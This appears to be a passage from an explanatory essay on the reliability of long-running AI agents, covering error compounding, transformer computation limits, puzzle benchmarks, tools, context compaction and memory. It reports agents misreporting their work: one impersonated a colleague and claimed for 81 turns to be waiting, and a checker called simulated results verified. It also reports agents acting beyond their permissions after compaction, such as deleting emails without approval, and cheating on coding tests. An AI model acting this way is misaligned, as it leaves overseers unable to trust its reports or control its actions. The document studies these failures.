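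Ord read this as a hazard rate that declines during a task. Zhao showed that the data can't support that reading, for the reason the two-half-lives example illustrates. As tasks get longer, a growing share of the successes comes from the easy kind of task, so the average hazard rate falls even if the rate within each task is constant or rising. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, and Zhao found no evidence in them of a declining hazard rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the runs even suggested a rising rate, assuming that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task.

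The dispute matters because the shape of the curve decides how long a task an agent can do at 99%. These are the horizons that would follow from a 50% horizon of exactly 40 hours, about the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra:

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 13 hours | 35 minutes |
| Weibull with a shape of 0.6 | 6 hours | 2 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve with the slope of Opus 4.6 | 4 hours | 1 minute |

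Estimates of the 80% horizon differ by a factor of three, and those of the 99% horizon by a factor of about 30. The analysis that changed Ord's mind also compared the Weibull curve with METR's logistic one, and the two fitted about equally well. Ord pointed out that their 99% horizons differ twentyfold and that the data don't show which is right. He called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". Chen and colleagues list it as an open problem whether reliability on long tasks follows any general theory. Claims that current agents can or can't work for a given number of hours at 99% reliability depend on the choice of curve.

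### The same formula turned round

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, took LeCun's formula and drew the opposite conclusion from it. If p is the accuracy per step, the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate s is

n = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and with 99.99%, 6,931 steps. On a test made of short questions, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would raise the score by less than one percentage point.

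Each doubling of the number of steps, n, requires the error rate to halve, so accuracy has to go from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, and so on. A chart of accuracy would flatten while the length of the tasks grew exponentially, so flattening test scores don't by themselves show a plateau. The formula leaves out costs, however, so it doesn't rule out the economic version of the hypothesis. If each halving of the error rate takes ten times as much computing power as the last, progress could still become unaffordable.

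Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed LeCun's premises for this calculation. The two sides use the same premises and algebra, and disagree only about whether e will keep falling. LeCun treats e as fixed in his slide, while METR's trend suggests that it has fallen considerably since 2023.

### How the error rate changes during a run

Sinha and colleagues then tested the premises with a task that should be difficult only because of its length. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond what the model was given. All but the two smallest models in the main experiment got the first turn right every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made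 a mistake in more than half of its runs.

The error rate per turn also rose as the run went on. Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To find out which, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models, with more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were just as vulnerable to this effect. The researchers call it self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from pretraining, which trains a model to continue a text in the style it began in.

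That result contradicts the premises that errors are independent and that they are equally likely at every step. It also supports the oldest complaint about AutoGPT, that a text predictor whose input includes its own mistakes will make more of them.

But these models had to answer without reasoning first. When the researchers let the Qwen3 models reason before answering, accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for the right answer instead of a plausible continuation. Alternatively, they suggest, the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns.

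Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add up even two words. At 80% accuracy, DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason, managed about 200, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 1,000. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one fatal error every 4,500 steps.

The task repeats one action and doesn't let the model go back and fix a total, so it is weak evidence about the mistakes an agent makes when each step is different. Deleting the history also helped, but only because the running total contains everything the model needs. A bookkeeper may need the history, since an invoice from the first hour could explain a discrepancy in the sixth.

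Task length still had some effect on accuracy when the model used reasoning. Zhao gave the model the same 24 arithmetic steps either as a complete task or as the first half of a 48-step task. It got all 24 right in 87% of runs in the short version and 72% in the long one. In a follow-up, among runs with no earlier errors, the model failed somewhere in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of runs when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop of 32 percentage points on chains of 48 and 96 steps.

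The second half of the long version also went worse than the first. In the first experiment, the chance of getting all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than the chance of getting the first 24 right twice in separate tries. When Zhao started a new task at step 25 with the correct value supplied, the error rate fell back to that of a short task. Splitting a long job should therefore help, as long as someone or something can confirm the intermediate results.

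Other experiments come closer to LeCun's formula. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs on tasks of controlled length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a curve in which each extra step multiplies the success rate by the same fraction. In the other eight, the best fit was a threshold, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some length and then collapsing. The only other shape tested was a straight line, so the result doesn't rule out an error rate that changes slowly. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model, so a model doesn't have a single error rate e that holds across tasks.

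### Repairing mistakes

The third premise, that no mistake can be repaired, is the least realistic for an agent that can rerun a program or reopen a file. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do harm, the effective error rate is

e × (1 − r)

With an error rate e of 1% and a repair rate r of 90%, the effective error rate is 0.1%, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% without repair to 90%. Repairing 90% of errors therefore helps exactly as much as making 90% fewer. To finish 1,000 steps with 99% success at the same 1% error rate, an agent would have to repair 99.9% of its errors without introducing new ones.

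People seem to be good at catching their own mistakes. Ord noted that the people in METR's study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may have been correcting their errors along the way, or the long tasks may have revealed the difference between strong and weak participants, which is the mixture problem again.

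Agents have also become better at correcting their mistakes. METR's staff read failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) and saw that a GPT-4 model from late 2023 tended to repeat an action that had failed, while a later model was much more likely to try something else. Two studies from 2026 examine failures in long runs more closely, and neither offers encouraging evidence that agents correct their mistakes.

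In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON, which gradually lengthens tasks by adding necessary actions or joining several tasks together. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent's wasted actions don't count. Finding and buying headphones under $200, for example, takes eight. They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. An agent that could reliably move one block failed completely once a robot task needed three moves in a row, while web agents coped with similar numbers of steps.

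As tasks got longer, bad plans and forgotten instructions became the main kinds of failure. A language model classified the failures, and its labels agreed well with human ones on a sample of 40 runs. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that larger base models won't be enough and that planning and memory need improvements of their own. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because their data show which failures are most common at a given length, but not whether those failures are becoming rarer from one generation of models to the next.

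The second study, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), traced the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The paper opens with a case from a simulated software company, in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. Instead of looking Turner up in the directory, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The agent made its mistakes at the start and never went back to check them, so it would be wrong to count those turns as 81 failed steps.

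The 95 runs follow a similar pattern. In half of them, the fault occurred before the agent was 18% of the way through. In 74 runs, later steps relied on the wrong belief or result. Errors therefore cluster, which makes the compounding formula too pessimistic if e counts every wrong step. Suppose 1% of all steps are wrong, but errors come in bursts of ten that share a single cause. A 100-step task then contains 0.1 bursts on average, so the agent gets through without one about 90% of the time, rather than the 37% the formula gives. Clustering has limits, however, because in 34 of the failed runs a second, unrelated fault also contributed to the failure.

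The early start is harder to interpret. If the hazard rate were constant, then on tasks that an agent completes half the time, the typical fatal error would come about 40% of the way through a failed run. A figure of 18% suggests that the first decisions are the most dangerous, which makes sense if they set the plan for the rest of the run. But the method also lowers the figure. The annotators looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, and an agent that gets stuck after a mistake lengthens its run, so the mistake falls earlier as a percentage of the total. Zhao's arithmetic chains, which involved no planning, went wrong towards the end. Fatal errors may therefore tend to come early in work that depends on a plan and late in long, repetitive work.

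In 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run ended, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

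These numbers can't be used to estimate r, because the sample leaves out successful runs, including any in which the agents repaired every error. An estimate would have to count the errors in those runs too. Some repairs worked even in the failed runs: in 11 of them, people had previously marked an earlier step as the decisive mistake, and in most of these the agents had fixed that mistake before another one made the run fail. The annotations also came from a language model and no person checked them, although the model placed the fault within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs that had one.

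The study shows that repairing a run often takes more than letting the agent try again. Returning the agent to the moment before its mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, which a restarted agent would have followed again.

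## Keeping track of a changing situation with limited computation

In the compounding argument, an agent can do every step but occasionally makes mistakes. Another argument for a plateau is that a transformer cannot do some steps at all, because it does only a limited amount of computation before producing each piece of text. If so, no amount of training would eliminate errors on those steps.

Suppose five drawers hold a cup, a key, a pen, a phone and a stamp, in that order, and someone keeps swapping the contents of two drawers. After swaps of drawers 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, then 1 and 5, the cup is back in drawer 1 and the key is in drawer 5. Writing down the new arrangement after each swap makes this easy. It is much harder to read a list of 200 swaps and immediately name the contents of drawer 3, because the effect of each swap depends on all the earlier ones. Stock levels and account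 balances change in the same way, one event at a time.

### What a transformer can compute before it answers

A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer gathers information from earlier positions in the text, an operation called attention, and then transforms the result. A longer text takes more computation, but each layer does the extra work in parallel, so the number of operations that can build on one another stays the same. A harder question of the same length doesn't get more computation. Sikka and Sikka measured Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, and found that it ran exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token input, whether it was a question about renewable energy or an algebra puzzle.

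A network could take a shortcut with the drawers. Two consecutive swaps amount to one rearrangement, so it could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, and the network has a fixed number of layers. Most complexity theorists believe no method can handle lists of any length in a fixed number of rounds.

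In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains by writing intermediate text before it answers. They had proved the result in the first row of this table in earlier work.

| Length of the intermediate text | What the network can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰ |
| Grows with the logarithm of the input length | At most, problems that need very little memory |
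| Grows in proportion to the input length | Can follow anything with a fixed number of possible states |
| Grows as a fixed power of the input length | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

TC⁰ contains the problems that a parallel circuit can solve with a depth that stays the same however long the input gets. Multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰. Theorists believe that tracking the five drawers, which have 120 possible arrangements, is outside it, although a fixed-depth shortcut exists for four drawers. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. Sorting a list and matching two ledgers are well within this limit.

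Intermediate text helps because everything the model writes goes back into the network as input. If the model writes down the arrangement of the drawers after each swap, the next step needs only that arrangement and one more swap. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses the same idea to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at one token per step. A transformer can simulate any Turing machine if there is no limit on the length of the text, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

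These theorems show what is possible for some setting of the weights. The proof constructs such weights by hand, for an idealised version of attention and a slightly modified network. It doesn't show that training would produce them, or how often a trained network would make mistakes. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that running a large model for polynomially many steps would often be impractical.

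The negative result implies that some list of swaps is too long for a given network to follow without writing anything down, but it doesn't give the length. A model with several dozen layers may have room for ten or twenty rounds of pairing, if it learned the method in training. Neither result gives an error rate or a maximum task length for an actual agent.

### The argument that agents can neither do nor check hard tasks

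Sikka and Sikka draw a much stronger conclusion from the same kind of limit. Attention over N tokens takes on the order of N²·d operations, where d is the count of numbers that represent each token, and they treat this as the model's total computation. Some tasks need more, such as multiplying large matrices or listing every possible string of a given length. They conclude that a model given such a task, or an agent built on that model, will "unavoidably hallucinate". They add that checking an answer often takes as much computation as finding it, so a second agent can't verify the first one's work. Their example is the claim that a route is the shortest one through 20 cities, which a checker could confirm by comparing it with about 10¹⁷ other routes.

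The argument mistakenly applies a limit on producing one token to a whole response. The amount of computation in attention limits what the network can do in a single pass, which produces one token, but a response of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 passes. Matrix multiplication takes polynomial time, so by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem a transformer can do it with enough intermediate text. Their paper does contain a limit of the kind Sikka and Sikka have in mind. With t tokens of intermediate text and an input of length n, a transformer can do no more than a computer could in roughly t² + n² steps, but this limit rises as the chain of thought gets longer.

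Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for doubting that reasoning models escape this limit. First, they argue that each token still comes from the same limited operation, and a single step might need more computation than that. This argument fails for polynomial-time problems, because the model can divide the work into smaller steps. Second, they argue that reasoning models can't write nearly enough tokens for many complex tasks. This constraint is real, but it depends on how much time and money a company will spend. They present both reasons as intuitions and leave a rigorous analysis for later.

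Their threshold is also hard to apply to a particular job. Llama-3.2-3B uses 3,072 numbers per token, so N²·d for 17 tokens is under 900,000 operations, about 120,000 times less than the number they measured. Formulas like N²·d describe how the amount of computation grows and leave out constant factors. For matrices, Sikka and Sikka predict failure once the dimensions exceed the size of the model's vocabulary, which is often more than 100,000 tokens. A matrix that large has over ten billion entries, far too many to fit in a context window.

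Tools weaken the argument further. When an agent writes a program and the harness runs it, an ordinary processor does the calculation, so the amount of computation attention requires is irrelevant. A textbook method finds the shortest route through 20 cities in a few hundred million operations, which takes a laptop seconds. The 10¹⁷ comparisons are necessary only if the checker can't use shortcuts, as Sikka and Sikka stipulate. With thousands of cities, proving that a route is the shortest can be infeasible for any computer, in which case a company's logistics staff couldn't do it either.

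Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems, and several models working together, can do more than a single model can. An agent with tools is a composite system, so this concession undoes most of what they conclude about agents from their theorem.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025) reports the Apple experiment that Sikka and Sikka cite against reasoning models. It tested models on four puzzles that could be lengthened without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two involved swapping rows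 of checkers and restacking blocks. Models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. But every reasoning model's accuracy fell to about zero on every puzzle once the puzzle was large enough. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. Solution length alone doesn't explain the failures, because Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Hanoi puzzle but only about four in River Crossing.

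*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) points out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so Apple had scored models as failing at impossible puzzles. It also argues that models sometimes cut their answers short on purpose, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Writing out all 32,767 moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. When asked for a program that prints the moves instead, several models did very well in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

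The limit on output length explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. By Lawsen's revised estimate, the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed were enough for 12 or 13 disks, but most models collapsed before nine. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and reported that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still broke down at around eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, however, it managed 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. The hard cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves far fewer ways to succeed.

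*BeyondBench* (2025) prints a run in which Qwen3-4B, a small open model, lost track of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The puzzle had seven disks and takes 127 moves to solve. The model made 22 correct moves, then broke the rules by putting disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It made 40 more invalid moves and, at move 63, wrongly reported that all the disks had reached the final peg.

A sudden drop in accuracy doesn't require reasoning itself to break down. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, start from an ideal transformer that solves the task perfectly, of the kind the theorems say exists. They assume that a trained model's weights are slightly off, so that small errors in attention add up over the text until their sum crosses a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. Their formula has two fitted numbers, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which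 an error can go. When q is 2, accuracy on a task of length c is

1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

If such a model gets half its attempts right at length 100, the formula predicts accuracy of almost 100% at length 25, 94% at length 50 and 16% at length 200. A constant error rate per step would give 84%, 71% and 25%. The formula's predictions would look like a collapse on a chart, even though the noise rate stays the same. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with 200,000 prompts on eight tasks and three models. It fitted most of the results well but failed completely in one case.

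Later models show the same pattern. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy again dropped abruptly beyond a certain size, which varied by puzzle, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro have since been replaced by newer models, for which there is less evidence. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, by James, describes a ten-room game whose hardest puzzle is a room that rotates when the player turns a crank in the next room. Claude Opus 5 solved it, but this is one person's test of one small game.

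Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, welcomed Apple's results but conceded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He answered that people invented computers for this kind of problem, but an agent can use one too.

### How much a tool recovers

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measures how much difference that makes. Its main test resembles the drawers example. The model has to put 8, 12 or 16 items into a given order by swapping neighbours, and it must find the swaps as well as keep track of them. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. For the twelve models tested, unaided accuracy fell below 50% at depths between 19 and 31.

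These are the results for four of the models on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps:

| Model | Unaided | Told the depth of the puzzle | With a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17% | 21% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 34% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 41% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 46% | 93% |

The twelve models scored between 17% and 42% unaided and between 76% and 94% with the solver. Encouraging the models to reason for longer added about one percentage point.

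Guo and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 worked solutions of optimal length, and its accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. They had predicted a gain of less than 3 points if the limit came from the architecture, so they interpret the result as support for an "architectural ceiling". But one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, is limited evidence for that claim. Their theory doesn't establish a ceiling either. They calculate that attention has far more total capacity than these puzzles need, so they add an assumption that each step gets less reliable as the chain grows. They say the link between capacity and this decline in reliability is unproven. They also ran the reasoning models at medium effort, which may have understated what the models could do.

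GPT-5 kept a running total over more than 1,000 additions in the test by Sinha and colleagues, so 19 to 31 steps is not a general limit. In that test, the model already had the plan and only had to carry it out.

The results suggest that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to reach greater depth. The open models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached depths of 19 or 20, and those with 70 to 72 billion reached 28. Doubling the depth would take about 76 times as many weights, according to the trend that Guo and colleagues fitted to these four models. But o3-mini reached 31, deeper than the larger o3, so training and the way a model reasons also matter.

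In the curve fitted to GPT-4o, the error rate starts at about 2% per swap and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each further swap. Accuracy falls to 50% after 22 swaps, but it stays above 95% for only about two.

A model's limits matter little for most workplace agents if a tool removes them. The harness and its tools are part of the current architecture as defined earlier, and offices already keep records of changing situations. A bookkeeper uses a ledger instead of remembering every entry, and an agent can query the ledger too. Shojaee and colleagues left tools out because they wanted to study reasoning. They also doubt that a model that can't follow a sequence of steps could write complex code or coordinate several tools. Lawsen's Hanoi test is a counterexample, at least for a familiar puzzle. The program for 15 disks is no longer than the one for three, so writing it is much easier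 than making the moves.

Guo and colleagues' solver was close to ideal, however, because it was an exact program for that puzzle. Models still failed 6% to 24% of the time because they garbled the input or miscopied the result. An office would have to keep checking work with that error rate. A less powerful tool may also leave the hard part to the model. In *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026), models played the detective game Clue with a tool that kept a table of the remaining possibilities. GPT-4o-mini made incorrect deductions at about the same rate with the table as without it.

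An agent also has to find the relevant facts before a tool can compute anything from them. The agent that checked the law firm's ledgers never opened the document it needed. Limited computation doesn't explain that mistake, because the correction the agent missed was a single transfer.

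## Long contexts, memory and learning on the job

An agent on a long job can lose information it has already read, because its context window holds only so much text and its weights don't change as it works. Critics conclude that agents will lose track of long jobs and won't get better at a job by doing it.

### What happens when the context window fills up

Several models released in 2026 can read about a million tokens at once, but a long job can still produce more text than a model can hold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of a demanding programming benchmark produces several hundred thousand tokens on average, more than many models' context windows can hold.

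When the context window is nearly full, the harness has to remove something. The simplest method is to replace the results of old tool calls with short placeholders. The agent can then see that it opened an invoice, but not what was on it.

Most harnesses also use *compaction*. When the window is about 90% to 95% full, the harness prompts the model to summarise its work so far, discards the conversation and starts a new one from the summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that anything the summary leaves out is unavailable to the model for the rest of that session.

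A harness can also save the old text to a file so that nothing is lost, but the file helps only if the agent opens it at the right moment. Salle and colleagues tested this by saving the full history before each summary and telling the agent where to find it. None of the models did measurably better. On a test of reproducing research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest of them, scored about 0.24 with the saved history and 0.38 with only the summary.

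### How an agent loses a rule

Suppose an agent has four days to close a company's books. On Monday the controller tells it to propose corrections but not to post any without approval, and it complies all day. On Tuesday the context window fills up and the harness asks for a summary. The model lists the accounts it has finished, the corrections it has found and the next steps, but leaves out the approval rule, which it can carry on without. On Wednesday the controller types "continue", and the agent posts the corrections. The books balance and no error message appears. Thursday's summary can't bring the rule back because it builds on Tuesday's.

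In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced this failure with an email inbox. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until they said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent broke it in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the other 25 (8%).

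Repeating the rule right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have continued because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the task had changed from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam.

In a wider set of tests, compaction preserved only 17% of such rules on average. Most of those summaries came from small open models, and stronger models preserve more. Salle and colleagues used a programming test with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.7 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.8, and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.5. Across the models, the average number of missing rules rose from about 0.9 after the first compaction to 1.9 after the tenth, even though the models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should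 persist.

The researchers then looked at 44 real coding sessions with human users. Compaction lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. This is probably because an agent can reread its own files to see what it was building, whereas a prohibition usually exists only in the conversation. Test scores mostly measure the finished product, so they can stay the same even when rules are lost. However, the cheating in these experiments began before the first compaction, so lost rules don't explain it.

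This failure looks fixable without a new architecture. Wang and colleagues had a separate program copy the user's rules into a list and attach it to every summary, which preserved more than 90% of the rules. Anand (2026), in *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, recommends enforcing the most important rules with ordinary software that blocks any action that breaks them, instead of relying on the model. In the bookkeeping example, the ledger would block any correction that the controller hadn't approved. Both methods need a person or program to recognise that a sentence is a rule. It's harder to list everything else an agent might need later, such as why it rejected an obvious-looking correction on the first day.

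### Why a longer window isn't enough

A larger window delays compaction, but models tend to get less accurate as the text they read gets longer. *Slipstream* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Du and colleagues in which accuracy fell by between 13.9% and 85%, even though the text still contained all the relevant information. More recent measurements show the same decline in Muse Glimmer-30B, a small Meta model. The test, called MRCR, requires a model to pick out the right one of several similar passages in a long text. With eight such passages, Muse Glimmer-30B scored 26% at 32,000 tokens, 19% at 64,000 and 13% at 128,000.

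Those scores come from *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), which also cites MRCR results for much stronger models at a million tokens. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 83.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9. So the older finding that language models overlook facts buried in a long text no longer describes the best models well, at least when the prompt specifies what to find.

Whether repeated compaction steadily degrades the work, another older worry, also depends on the model. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing research papers when Salle and colleagues made it summarise its context more often, but GPT-5.4 did not, even in runs with 16 or more compactions.

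But an agent that can find a passage in a long context may still work poorly with a long history behind it. Froger and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tested this by giving agents ordinary benchmark tasks one after another in the same session, with the conversation and the agent's files carried over from each task to the next. They used GAIA2, which simulates a smartphone with email, a calendar and contacts, in sessions of up to 20 tasks. They also used SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software problems, with up to 40 from the same codebase in a session. Each agent also did every task in a fresh session, under the same grading, so the only difference was the accumulated history.

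With a 200,000-token window that was compacted when it filled up, Opus 4.6 solved 50.2% of the software problems, compared with 51.0% in fresh sessions. GPT-5.4 solved 53.6% instead of 53.8%, and DeepSeek v4 Pro solved 44.3% instead of 50.4%. The researchers then enlarged the window to a million tokens, which kept almost the entire history. Every model got worse, with GPT-5.4 losing 4.3 percentage points, Opus 4.6 losing 7.1 and DeepSeek losing 15.1. Opus 4.6 can find a passage in a million tokens more than 90% of the time, so retrieval failures probably don't explain most of its loss.

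A very small window of 32,000 tokens also caused problems, lowering accuracy in fresh sessions on GAIA2 by 2 to 12 points. Keeping too much history and summarising too often both hurt performance, and changing the window size reduces one problem but worsens the other.

### The argument that agents can't learn on the job

Even if engineers solved these problems and an agent never lost a fact in the middle of a job, it would still start its next job with the same weights. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made this the central point of a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Patel had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips to post, and rated the models five out of ten at such tasks. A new human editor might not do better at first, but would improve by noticing what the audience likes and learning the boss's preferences. With a model,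 the user can only keep rewriting the instructions.

Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next one, who has to play from them alone. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became.

Patel acknowledges that models learn within a session. When he rewrote the first few paragraphs of an essay he was drafting with a model, its later suggestions improved, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary, could erase it even sooner. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undid an optimisation that had taken a lot of work because the summary left out the reason for it.

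Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. But Patel also put even odds on AI being able, by 2032, to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In a December 2025 update on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel expected a lab to release something it called continual learning within a year, but thought human-level continual learning could take another five to ten years.

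A related argument is that much of what an experienced employee knows is specific to the firm, such as which supplier's invoices are always wrong, why the software has a strange exception, and whose approval really matters. None of this is on the internet, so pretraining can't supply it, and the pieces often depend on one another. If the firm could replace the person doing a job halfway through with a capable stranger and a folder of notes, an agent with fixed weights might be able to do it too. If the stranger would need six months to become useful, the job is much harder for the agent, because it has to rebuild six months of knowledge from text every time it starts.

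The time-horizon trend can't settle this disagreement, because the people whose task times METR measures have none of the experience that Patel considers most important. An agent could go from a one-hour horizon to a one-week horizon and still be no better at a particular firm's work in June than it was in January.

### Notes, retrieval and further training

One reply is that an agent can write things down. In an internal test of information search, Anthropic found that combining a note-taking tool with automatic deletion of old tool results improved performance by 39%. Salle and colleagues report that deletion alone improved it by 29%, so the notes probably contributed less.

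Khanal and colleagues got a much less favourable result in *Beyond pass@1*. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing, and collected 23,392 runs. In about half of the runs, the agent had an extra tool for saving notes, and the harness inserted all the saved notes into the prompt on every turn. Scores measured the share of each task that the agent completed, with more weight on the important parts. On tasks that would take a person more than half an hour, the notes didn't raise any model's score, and the researchers classed six models as worse off and four as unaffected. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and Mistral Small 3.2's fell from 0.71 to 0.58.

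The count of six is somewhat arbitrary. A drop of 0.03 counted as harm for two models but as no effect for DeepSeek V3, and only four models lost more than that. More importantly, the experiment provides little evidence about learning on the job. Every run started in a fresh workspace, so the agent had no earlier experience to draw on, and its notes mostly repeated what was already in the conversation. Saving and rereading them used up steps and part of a fixed allowance of 120,000 input tokens. The result is good evidence that a simple notepad can make an agent do worse on a single task, but it doesn't show whether notes from one month would help with work in the next.

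An agent's choice of what to write down also matters. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept ten and got much further. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, rather than information it could easily look up again.

Notes also go out of date. In *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, Bronsdon (2026) cites a test in which the facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. A firm that changed its approval limits would have the same problem unless someone deleted the old limits from the agent's notes.

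Once there are too many notes to read, the agent needs *retrieval*, in which software searches the stored text and places the most relevant pieces in the context window. This works best when the agent's question resembles the note it needs. Lorica describes a failure in a system that had stored a rule for every puzzle that would come back later, but selected six memory entries before seeing each puzzle. When a puzzle returned and the right rule was in storage, the agent received it only 40 times out of 154.

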